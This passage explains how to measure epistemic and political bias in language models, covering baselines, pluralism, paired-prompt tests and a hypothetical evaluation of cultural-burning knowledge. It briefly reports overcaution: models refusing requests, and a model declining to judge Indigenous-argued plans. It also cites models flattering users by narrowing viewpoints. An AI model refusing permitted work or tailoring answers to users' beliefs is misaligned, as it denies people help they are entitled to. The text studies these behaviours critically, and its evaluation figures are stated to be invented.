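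The most serious limit for worldview research is that many different claims can belong to one epistemic framework. A model could explain a failed maize harvest with 100 claims about rainfall, soil, seed and insects that all treat the drought as weather, as Rudo does. The 200 proofs about primes also all meet the same standard of mathematical proof.

Entropy can separate the range of claims from the range of frameworks. If coders assign each cluster of claims to one kind of explanation k, with share pₖ, then

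H(claims) = H(kinds) + Σₖ pₖ H(claims within k).

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the sum into a product:

effective claims = effective kinds × effective claims per kind.

Suppose one model makes 100 equally common claims, all about natural causes. It has 1 × 100 = 100 effective claims. A second model makes 20 claims about natural causes and 20 about offences that brought the drought as punishment, all equally common, so it has 2 × 20 = 40. Only the second model covers both farmers' views, because the first offers nothing that Tendai, who sees the drought as a punishment, would recognise as an explanation. Reporting only the total would rank the first model higher, which is wrong for this purpose.

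Coders can't always tell which kind of explanation a claim belongs to after software has extracted it from an answer. Rudo could cite "The rain stopped in January" as a measurement, while Tendai could cite it as evidence of an offence. Wright and colleagues' method would put both uses in the same cluster, so coders need to read the claim in the original answer and record what the model infers from it.

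## Choosing the baseline against which bias is judged

Different baselines can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. In one example from Wingate and colleagues' study of religion in models' answers, GPT-5.4 answered "How old is the universe?" with a figure of about 13.8 billion years and the measurements behind it. The researchers treat this as an omission because the reply leaves out creation narratives and the long dialogue between cosmology and religious belief, but an astronomer would probably call it a good answer.

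### What the 65 percent means

The paper gives this question a human expectation score of 0.65 and a model score of 0.00. The human score comes from a survey about conversations between two ordinary people, so it doesn't show that 65 percent of people want religion in a chatbot's answer. The researchers also reduced the survey's five-point ratings to 0 or 1 without stating where they made the cut. If the middle rating, "Maybe", counted as 1, many of the 65 percent may have had only a weak expectation. Only about 32 people rated the question, so the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way.

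The model score is more certain. If even one of the 27 models had mentioned religion, the score would have risen to 0.04, so none of them did.

The researchers' own selection rules are also a reason not to call the answer biased. They used language models to filter questions from real conversations, with instructions to discard those that were mainly factual or scientific. A question about the age of the universe should not have been in the pool under that rule, although questions from religious contributors did not go through the filter.

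### Five baselines

| Baseline | Data it needs | Verdict on the purely scientific answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population views | A survey of what people believe | Biased, if part of the population believes in a recent creation |
| User expectations | A survey of what users expect or want from an answer | Biased, if the score of 0.65 carries over to chatbots |
| Expert consensus | A survey of specialists or a review of research | Not biased |
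| Equal treatment | Answers to pairs of mirrored requests | None, until the researcher has a second answer to compare |
| Range of reasonable answers | A list of defensible answers | Depends on whether a recent creation counts as reasonable |

A baseline of population views rewards a model for giving each answer as often as people do. Suppose 30 percent of a country believes that God created the universe within the last 10,000 years. A model that matched the country would give that answer in three conversations out of ten, regardless of who asked. Matching is useful for a model that predicts survey results, but it is a poor way to answer a student's question, and it makes the answer that counts as correct depend on the country.

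Judging a model against users' expectations can reveal omissions that specialists would miss, such as grief advice that never mentions a funeral rite. But a model that gives people what they expect may flatter them. Mundada and colleagues found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user's belief was revealed, so the users who most needed another view may have been less likely to get it.

Using expert consensus as the baseline rewards accuracy, and works best where specialists can check their claims. It fails on questions where nobody has the relevant expertise, such as whether to forgive a brother, and on questions where the choice of experts decides the result. A panel of cosmologists and a panel of theologians might disagree about what a complete answer on the universe should contain. Reference answers can also be biased. *On Knowledge in AI* (Kraft, 2025) reports on a study of 30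 popular tests of question answering and reading comprehension. All but one were in English, and several had content skewed towards male, Christian and Western subjects.

Equal treatment judges a model by whether it handles opposing requests equally well, so evaluators don't need to establish which side is correct. A model could therefore pass by being equally unhelpful to everyone, or by writing equally persuasive essays arguing that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and that it is 6,000 years old. Evaluators therefore still have to decide which requests deserve equal treatment.

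When the baseline is the range of reasonable answers, a model scores well for covering that range and doesn't have to match how common each answer is in the population. The weakness of this baseline is that researchers have to define "reasonable" before they can measure anything.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024) distinguished three ways for a model to accommodate disagreement, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarise:

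- **Overton pluralism:** one answer presents all the reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that people accept as part of public debate.
- **Steerable pluralism:** users can get an answer from a particular perspective by asking for it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** over many answers, the model gives each view as often as a particular population holds it.

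GPT-5.4's reply about the universe fails the Overton test if a religious account belongs in the range of reasonable answers. The same model could still be steerable if it gives a good Hindu or Jewish account of creation when asked.

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. These two tests can conflict. The claim that the Earth is 6,000 years old fails the evidence test, but it could pass the agreement test in a country with many creationists. Since an answer has to pass only one test, the claim would then count as reasonable, and GPT-5.4's answer would be incomplete.

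#### Measuring the reasonable range

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the viewpoints for their benchmark by having participants write their own opinions and then vote on other people's statements. Software grouped participants who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's members rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective. A question's coverage is the share of its viewpoints that the answer covers.

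A question about gun control produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only two of them, the demand for stricter laws, held by about 61 percent of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5 percent. Its coverage is 2/6 ≈ 0.33, or about 0.66 if each viewpoint is weighted by the share of participants who held it. Omitting a small group's viewpoint lowers the unweighted score as much as omitting the majority's, but lowers the weighted score only slightly.

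Even choosing the best of the eight models' answers for each viewpoint would have covered only 69 percent of the viewpoints. But a score of 1 may be impossible for any readable answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that people with the same viewpoint don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

No step in this method checks whether a viewpoint is reasonable. That matters less for gun control, because the researchers deliberately chose questions about values. If they had asked about the age of the universe, a large enough group of creationists would have made creationism a viewpoint that every complete answer had to represent.

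Because a model can raise its coverage by listing unsupported views, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* pairs coverage with validity. If M is the set of views in the answer and H is the set that people support or regard as defensible,

validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

An answer that includes all six views on gun control and six invented ones has a coverage of 1 but a validity of 0.5. The paper also describes letting H vary between groups of people instead of assuming that everyone accepts the same list.

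Covering more viewpoints may not make a model look more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted (r = −0.41, where a slant score further below zero means a stronger lean towards the Democrats). The comparison included only seven models, and chance alone would produce a correlation that strong more than one time in three. Still, a model can have high coverage and seem slanted. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the shared questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the earlier study.

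### Paired-prompt tests

A paired-prompt test applies the equal-treatment baseline. The researcher writes two requests for the same task from opposing sides, such as one for an essay in favour of the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. The model answers each in a separate conversation, and a grader compares the answers, which doesn't require anyone to decide which policy is better.

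#### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria:

- **even-handedness:** whether both answers engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence;
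- **opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side;
- **refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
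| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

The comparison isn't quite equal because Anthropic's system prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Gemini had none either and still scored highest, so a model can do well without such instructions. The models ranked differently on the other criteria. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of answers, but refused 5 percent of requests, while Grok 4 refused almost none.

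The grader was also one of the tested models. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time. If both graders pass 90 percent of pairs, they will agree on 82 percent by chance, so 92 percent agreement gives a κ of only about 0.56. They disagreed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. The result therefore depends on what the grader counts as help, even though the test has no correct answer.

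Anthropic has kept using the test, and its *Election safeguards update* reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. The gain came mainly from requests for funny stories with a political message and requests to persuade the user. Anthropic has revised the evaluation, so the 2025 and 2026 scores are not strictly comparable. Scores this close to 100 percent also leave little room to measure further improvement.

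#### OpenAI's test with five slants

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, which range from emotionally charged liberal ones through a neutral one to emotionally charged conservative ones. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
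- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than another;
- refusing without a good reason.

The worst scores were 0.138 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier ones. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the larger effect.

This design is further from a pure test of equal treatment because the liberal and conservative versions are often different questions. On immigration, one is about why conservatives oppose immigrants crossing the southern border, and another is about the biggest costs of an open border. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to develop the grading rules, so the test partly relies on a standard for good answers. Under the strict rules, even those reference answers did not score zero for bias.

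OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because few users ask politically slanted questions. If one reply in a thousand answered such a question, almost a tenth of those replies could show bias and the overall rate would still be below 0.01 percent.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise the companies' tests for covering only American liberal and conservative slant, using no human evaluations and poorly defining terms such as "balance". They also call the methods opaque, which is less fair to Anthropic because it published its prompts and grading instructions.

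### From political parties to epistemic frameworks

Suppose Tendai and Rudo, the farmers who disagree about the drought, each ask a model to write a talk for the village about the failed maize. Tendai asks for one that draws on what the elders and the diviner said, and Rudo asks for one that draws on rainfall records. Comparing the two talks would extend the paired-prompt method to epistemic frameworks, but the test would need several changes.

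Pairs are harder to write for epistemic frameworks than for American politics, where two large parties supply opposing positions. Frameworks don't come in pairs, so six of them would produce 15 pairs for every topic. The two requests in each pair should also express the same values. If only Tendai's request asked households to share their grain, a difference between the talks could come from the model's bias for or against sharing.

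The grading rules need to change too. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers offer similarly strong evidence, which works when both sides accept the same kinds of evidence. A grader that counts only measurements as evidence would mark down even an excellent version of Tendai's talk. People who use each framework should therefore judge the talk written for it, for example by whether they would be willing to deliver it themselves. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to describe each side's political views in ways that side would recognise and support.

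Graders should also look for distancing, where the model attributes a claim to someone else instead of stating it as fact. A model might write "the elders believe that the skipped ceremony stopped the rain" in Tendai's talk and "low rainfall killed the maize" in Rudo's. If it attributes 80 percent of the causal claims to someone else in Tendai's talk and 10 percent in Rudo's, the gap is 70 percentage points. The two talks could differ in this way even if they were equally long, polite and detailed.

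Equal treatment suits requests to explain or present a framework, but not every request for advice. If Tendai asks whether it will rain next week, the model should use the most accurate forecast available rather than place equal confidence in every method. Anthropic and OpenAI include a similar limit in their political standards. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Using equal treatment as the baseline therefore still requires a judgment about expert consensus or the range of reasonable views.

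Developers have published less about how they want models to handle religion. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of it in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the documents that set out how each company wants its models to behave. The researchers suggest that models' silence on religion is an unplanned result of training.

### Pluralism, relativism and three questions

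The choice between a single expert answer and a range of answers depends partly on a philosophical dispute about whether some ways of inquiring are better than others. Kraft contrasts the "view from nowhere", in which knowledge is independent of the people who produce it, with feminist philosophers' view that knowledge is social, situated and shaped by values. Kraft attributes the first view to AI engineers.

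Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, defends a social account of knowledge that still leaves room for objectivity. She argues in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) that a community's claims qualify as knowledge by surviving criticism from people with different assumptions. The community has to provide places for criticism, respond to it, share some public standards and keep status from deciding whose objections count. Paul Feyerabend argues in *Against Method* (1975) that scientists have made progress by breaking every supposed rule of method. In his view, a rival theory is valuable because it can lead people to evidence against the accepted theory that they would not otherwise have looked for.

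Boghossian argues that if no epistemic system's principles are correct, as relativists claim, then a relativist has no reason to follow one system's principles over another's. He also doubts that Galileo's opponent, Cardinal Bellarmine, used a fundamentally different system from Galileo's. Bellarmine relied on observation and deduction in daily life, so he needed a reason to set them aside for Scripture on questions about the heavens.

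These positions conflict less than they seem to. A pluralist can believe that many methods are worth trying and that some turn out to work better than others, and Longino's account allows a community to reject claims that fail under criticism. The implications of these positions for language models are easier to see when we consider particular questions.

For the factual question of how old the universe is, expert consensus is the best baseline, unless the user asks what creation means to believers. Critics of relativism would accept the cosmologists' figure because the methods behind it track the truth. Longino's account supports the same answer. GPT-5.4 cited several kinds of measurement, which scientists can criticise and check against each other, whereas a community that insisted on 6,000 years whatever the evidence would not be responding to criticism. Feyerabend gives a reason to study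 rival theories, but studying them doesn't require presenting them as equally likely.

**Must I forgive a brother who has never apologised?** Rejecting relativism about evidence doesn't settle this moral question. Someone can believe that there is one right answer and still have no measurement that would decide between the Jewish, Christian and therapeutic positions. Relativists and their opponents therefore both have grounds for using the range of reasonable answers as the baseline. That range is narrower for some moral questions, and a model that presented two sides on whether slavery was wrong would be less accurate.

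Suppose a farmer asks a model when to plant maize, and both an elder and the weather service have made forecasts. The weight each forecast gets should depend on the forecaster's track record. A pluralist would add that the elder may know which fields flood, which the weather service never recorded. A critic of relativism could agree and ask to check that too. Even when a forecast is accurate, good advice also depends on how much loss the user could withstand, since a farmer with no grain in reserve may sensibly avoid a risk that a richer neighbour would take.

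The right baseline depends on the question, so researchers should choose one for each question before they see the model's answers. Otherwise they could pick whichever baseline shows the bias they expected to find.

### Improving fairness without full neutrality

Wingate and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Maarten Buyl and colleagues, 2026), which found that the ideology of 19 models varied systematically with their geopolitical origin. Buyl and colleagues conclude that "maximal neutrality" may be "fundamentally impossible to achieve".

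Disagreement among 19 models doesn't prove that no model can be neutral, since one of them, or a twentieth, might be. The conflict between baselines is a stronger reason to doubt that neutrality is possible. An answer that gives only the scientific age of the universe departs from what the surveyed Americans expected, and one that offers a recent creation as an equal alternative departs from expert consensus. A compromise that mentions creation stories as religious traditions might satisfy most people, but a strict creationist could still object that it treats only one account as fact, so a developer has to choose whose objection matters more.

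A model can become fairer by a stated baseline even if no model could be neutral by every baseline. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) make this point in the title of their paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite.

Stray and colleagues offer a way to measure such improvement. They define a neutral answer as one that opposing sides approve of both highly and equally. If s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores, they first discard every answer for which another answer scores higher with one side and no lower with the other. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. Suppose three answers have approval scores of (0.90, 0.30), (0.70, 0.68) and (0.50, 0.50). Both sides prefer the second answer to the third, so they discard the third even though its scores are equal. They then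 choose the second over the first because its gap is 0.02 rather than 0.60.

The researchers tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed policies, including abortion and gun control. Participants stated their own position on an issue, then rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. On average, people on the liberal side approved more of the default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama than people on the other side did, but this was not true of Grok's answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote balanced answers, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. For these answers, the average difference in approval between the sides was below 5 percent, and people's approval was less than 10 percent lower than for answers that argued only for their own side.

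Approval can't replace the other baselines. Stray and colleagues studied only Americans and deliberately excluded purely factual disputes, asking whether people favour carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing. If they had included the age of the universe, the answer with the most equal approval could have been one that gave no age.

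## A worked evaluation that combines the methods

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model accepts Indigenous knowledge of fire and land management on the same terms as the science that government agencies use. Fire suits this test because people can check whether a planned burn went as predicted. If a model rejects a kind of plan that has usually worked, the researcher can criticise the rejection without first deciding whether all epistemic frameworks are equally good. The evaluation and its results are hypothetical, but the field evidence and published studies are real.

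### Evidence on cultural burning

Aboriginal Australians have used fire to look after land for tens of thousands of years, a practice now called cultural burning. The NSW Government's *Cultural Burning* describes burns at three sites on the south coast of New South Wales, where rangers lit patchy, low-intensity fires, often in cool and moist conditions. Government agencies also burn land to reduce the risk of bushfires, and call this prescribed burning.

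*Quantitative Assessment of the Effect of Agency-Led Prescribed Burns and Cultural Burns* (Murramarang Country, Davis and colleagues, 2024) compared the soil after the two kinds of burn. The first listed author, Murramarang Country, is the land where the study took place, so even counting authors by ethnicity would raise the ontological question of whether land can be an author.

| Soil measure | No recent burn | Indigenous-led burn | Agency-led burn |
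|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 3.8% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Organic matter | 8.6% | 12.9% | 12.0% |
| Moisture | 20.4% | 30.5% | 37.3% |

The soil had the most carbon after the Indigenous-led burn and the most moisture after the agency's. Soil organic matter did not differ significantly between the two burns. Each kind of burn had only one site, and the agency's took place eight months earlier, so location and timing may explain part of the result. At the three sites that the NSW Government describes, total carbon and nitrogen stayed largely stable after cultural burns.

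Charles Darwin University reports that the area of hot, late dry-season fires across northern Australia has halved in 15 years. It credits land managers who burn early in the dry season, but the figure does not separate Indigenous managers from others. *Plant Responses to a Re-emergence of Cultural Burning* (2025) concludes that woodland with few native plants needs weed treatment after a cultural burn. Natural Hazards Research Australia's *Cultural burning focus for inaugural First Nations Scholar* describes a planned comparison of cultural and hazard reduction burns at a range of sites, which should provide better evidence.

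These studies give a model no good reason to reject well-planned cultural burns in general, or to prefer them to agency burns in general. They test the practice, but not every explanation people give for it.

### Defining the construct

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish four levels of measurement: a broad background concept, an explicit definition that connects the concept to something observable, the instruments, and the resulting measurements. They argue that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments without explicitly defining the concept.

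The background concept is respect for Indigenous knowledge, which could mean mentioning Aboriginal people, treating elders as experts or supporting their control of land. The researcher defines it more narrowly, by how much the model's acceptance of a burn plan changes when only the framework behind the argument changes. "The same terms" also means that a better track record should raise acceptance equally in both frameworks and a dangerous plan should lower it equally. Without this requirement, a model that accepted every plan would get a perfect score.

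Writing the definition down before building the test lets people without technical training challenge it. In an example by Wallach and colleagues, people with disabilities might notice that a measure of demeaning text leaves out descriptions of them as "inspirational". In this evaluation, fire practitioners might object that they use both thermometers and the teachings of elders, so a strict division into two frameworks misrepresents their work. The researcher could then add plans that combine the two.

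*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes how some American health systems used patients' expected costs as a substitute for need when choosing who should get extra care. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and in one system only 18 percent of the patients selected for extra care were Black. Using an author's identity as a substitute for the author's framework would be a similar mistake.

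### Crossing author and framework

To separate identity from framework, the researcher writes four versions of each plan. An Indigenous or a non-Indigenous author argues for the burn from either agency science or Indigenous knowledge. For example:

- **Agency science:** "The litter weighs 14 tonnes per hectare and its lower layer is at 30 percent moisture, so a fire lit on Tuesday will stay low."
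- **Indigenous knowledge:** "The elders taught us to burn when dew lasts until mid-morning and the litter is damp underneath, so a fire lit on Tuesday will stay low."

In all four versions, the author then predicts that the fire will burn about half the litter and reports that 18 of the last 20 burns planned this way went as predicted. The author's job and training also stay the same. In a real evaluation, fire practitioners would write or correct the arguments.

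The model reads one version of the plan per conversation and decides whether to accept the plan's prediction. The researcher doesn't ask whether the burn should go ahead, because a model might object on ethical grounds to a non-Indigenous author using Indigenous knowledge without permission, even if it didn't doubt the knowledge. The researcher could also present two plans together and apply the choice model for conflicting claims, but presenting them separately makes the effects easier to calculate.

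The invented results for 40 plans are:

| Author | Agency science | Indigenous knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Indigenous | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.625 |
| Indigenous | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.605 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.44 | |

The effects are the differences between the averages:

author effect = 0.625 − 0.605 = 0.02,

framework effect = 0.79 − 0.44 = 0.35.

An audit that compared only Indigenous and non-Indigenous authors would find almost no difference in acceptance rates, although the model accepts far fewer plans argued from Indigenous knowledge. An audit that didn't vary the author's identity and the type of argument independently could instead overstate prejudice against Indigenous authors. If every Indigenous author argued from Indigenous knowledge and every other author from agency science, the gap in acceptance rates would be 0.80 − 0.43 = 0.37. The auditor might attribute that gap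 to prejudice against Indigenous authors, which accounts for only 0.02 of it.

The model may still be responding to the numbers in the agency argument rather than its framework. To test this, the researcher should add agency arguments based on an officer's judgement and Indigenous arguments with dated observations. If the gap disappears when both arguments are equally detailed, the model was probably responding to detail. Including dangerous plans, such as a burn on a hot and windy day, would show whether the model examines the plan at all.

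#### A precedent from research on competence

In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave three small open-weight models 2,000 questions about work in 20 occupations. Some prompts ended with only a demographic description of the user, such as "I'm a woman", while others added a relevant occupation. The researchers measured the reading level of the answers and used the models' activations to score how expert each model represented the user as being.

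The expertise score varied more between demographic groups than the reading level of the answers did, so testing only the answers would have missed some differences. Adding an occupation typically reduced the variation between groups in two models but often increased it in Gemma 2 9B. The score also seems to matter for decisions. Shifting Llama 3 8B's activations towards "novice" in a hiring task reduced the share of applicants it would hire from 95 to 41 percent.

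The evidence on race and gender is less clear. The paper's text describes differences in expertise scores between racial groups, but the caption of its main chart reports no significant differences by race or gender. Occupation also differs from epistemic framework, since two ecologists can argue from different kinds of knowledge. The study is a precedent for varying identity and qualifications separately, and for examining a model's internals as well as its answers when its weights are available.

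### Adding a questionnaire and open advice

The researcher's second method is a questionnaire. Its statements should describe a specific action in a specific situation, like those that best predicted behaviour for Kocielnik and colleagues. An example is "On the New South Wales south coast in May, a fire manager can rely on elders' knowledge to decide when to light a burn." A matching statement replaces elders' knowledge with agency measurements, and some statements in each set are reverse-worded. The score is the model's average agreement with the agency statements minus its average agreement with the Indigenous ones.

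The third method uses requests for advice that don't mention either framework, such as "I manage 30 hectares of dry eucalypt forest near the coast. How can I reduce the fire risk?" Coders give each answer a reasoning score from 0 to 2 for each framework, using the same scale as for the advice about forgiveness. An answer that suggests contacting the local Aboriginal land council but bases its whole plan on fuel measurements gets 0 for reasoning from Indigenous knowledge. The final score is again the difference between the two frameworks' scores.

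Each method needs its own conversations, since a model that had just rated the reliability of elders might give different advice about burning.

### Checking that the methods agree

The three scores may not measure the same thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a check that requires at least two traits and two methods. It treats every test score as the result of both the trait the test is meant to measure and the method used. A table of correlations can help separate their effects.

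For a second construct, the researcher chooses caution about fire, meaning a reluctance to support any deliberate burn. The burn plans measure it by the share of all plans that the model rejects, and the open advice by how often the model advises against burning. The invented correlations across 25 models are:

| | Framework preference, plans | Caution, plans | Framework preference, advice |
|---|---|---|---|
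| Caution, plans | 0.30 | | |
| Framework preference, advice | **0.60** | 0.15 | |
| Caution, advice | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.25 |

The bold numbers are correlations between two methods that measure the same construct. Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. The bold correlations should be clearly above zero. Here they are 0.60 and 0.55.
2. They should exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods, which are 0.15 and 0.10.
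3. They should exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method, which are 0.30 and 0.25.
4. The constructs should be related in a similar pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. This requirement is only informative with three or more constructs.

The plans and the advice meet the first three requirements. The two constructs still correlate more strongly within one method than across methods, which suggests that the format somewhat affects the scores. With 25 models, the correlation of 0.60 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.80, so the comparisons are less certain than they look in the table.

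Suppose the questionnaire's score for framework preference correlates at 0.10 with the score from the plans, but at 0.50 with the questionnaire's score for caution. The questionnaire then fails the third requirement. The researcher should report its result separately, as a measure of how models describe their views, and not average it with the other two.

Real tests often fail in this way. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1934 study in which classmates' ratings of children's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may have given children they liked high ratings for everything.

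#### Similar methods and shared mistakes

Researchers have applied the matrix to language models, but the results depend on how different the methods are. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two personality questionnaires. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes treating direct, paraphrased and translated prompts as separate methods. Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, so they would probably have placed both comparisons closer to reliability.

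Agreement above zero is also an easy standard to meet. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the first three requirements to models that play users with assigned personalities. Of 360 tests, 99 percent met the first requirement but only 68 percent met all three. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), two ways of profiling the same psychological traits barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.06.

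Strong agreement between the methods can still mislead if they share a mistake. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated can give "a false sense of security". For example, if the same author wrote all the plans, statements and coding rules, and thought of Indigenous knowledge only as old stories about fire, all three methods could produce matching results that measure only a caricature of that knowledge.

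### Dividing the variation by source

A model's framework effect will differ from plan to plan, from one wording to another and from run to run. To find out how much each source contributes, the researcher treats each plan as a question, writes several wordings of it and repeats each wording several times. One run consists of four replies, one for each combination of author and framework, and gives one estimate of the framework effect. With Q questions, W wordings of each and R runs of each wording, the variance of the average is

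V = σ_q² / Q + σ_w² / (QW) + σ_r² / (QWR),

where σ_q², σ_w² and σ_r² are the variances due to questions, wordings and runs. The square root of V is the standard error.

Suppose a pilot gives variances of 0.06 for questions, 0.03 for wordings and 0.15 for runs. The table shows three ways to double the number of replies.

| Questions | Wordings | Runs | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
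| 20 | 3 | 5 | 1,200 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 3 | 10 | 2,400 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 2,400 | 0.059 |
| 40 | 3 | 5 | 2,400 | 0.045 |

Doubling the runs hardly helps, although runs have the largest variance. The pilot already averages over 300 runs but only 20 questions, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions. Even an unlimited number of runs would reduce the standard error only to 0.059. New questions help more because each one also brings new wordings and new runs, but they have to be really different from the old ones.

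The formula assumes that each question has its own wordings. If the researcher puts every plan into the same three prompt templates, the wording term becomes σ_w² / W, which the researcher can reduce by adding templates but not by adding questions.

In Contreras's questionnaire study, the averages over 30 runs correlated at 0.999 with the averages calculated from answer probabilities, for the seven models whose probabilities were available. More runs would therefore have added almost nothing, and they couldn't have removed the disagreement between the direct questions and the scenarios.

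To compare models, the researcher also needs the variance between them. If the models' true framework effects have a variance of 0.016, the share of the observed variation that reflects real differences is

0.016 / (0.016 + V).

This is 0.80 for the pilot, where V is 0.004, and 0.89 with 40 questions, where V is 0.002. The real share would be somewhat higher if all models answered the same questions, because some plans are harder for every model to accept, and that part of the variation would cancel out. The noise-to-signal ratio for the cultural map can't provide this information, because it is calculated for one question at a time and leaves out the variation between questions.

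### What to report

Wallach and colleagues recommend that researchers always publish measurements together with the definition of the concept, the instruments and the checks on validity. For the invented evaluation, the main entries would be:

| Item | What the researcher states |
|---|---|
| Construct | The change in acceptance of a burn plan when only the framework behind it changes; coastal New South Wales only |
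| Baseline | Equal acceptance of plans with the same prediction and track record, chosen before testing |
| Writers and checkers | Names or roles of the fire practitioners and agency scientists, what they changed and where they disagreed |
| Wordings | The full text of every version, with results for each wording |
| Models | Exact versions, test dates, system prompts and temperature |
| Refusals | The number for each combination of author and framework |
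| Uncertainty | Framework effect 0.35, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.44 based on 40 questions |

The researcher has to justify the baseline as well as name it. Of the five possible baselines, equal treatment fits here because the plans have equal records and the field evidence doesn't show that either kind of burn works better in general. If later studies found that one kind worked much better on the coast, the researcher would have to reconsider the baseline. The researcher also has to report a confidence interval for the author effect, because an estimate of 0.02 is evidence of equal treatment only if the interval excludes large effects.

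Practitioners should help define the construct as well as check the finished plans. For example, members of the Ulladulla Local Aboriginal Land Council carried out the soil study jointly with University of Wollongong researchers (University of Wollongong, 2024). Practitioners can also identify knowledge that their community doesn't want in a public test.

How the researcher counts refusals can change the main result. Suppose that out of every 100 plans argued from Indigenous knowledge, the model accepts 44, rejects 36 and declines to judge 20, often on the grounds that only the local community can decide. Out of every 100 plans argued from agency science, it accepts 79, rejects 21 and declines none. If the researcher drops the refusals, acceptance of Indigenous knowledge rises to 44/80 = 0.55 and the framework effect shrinks from 0.35 to 0.24. Declining may be a way to show respect, but it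 denies the person who proposed the burn an assessment that everyone who argues from agency science receives.
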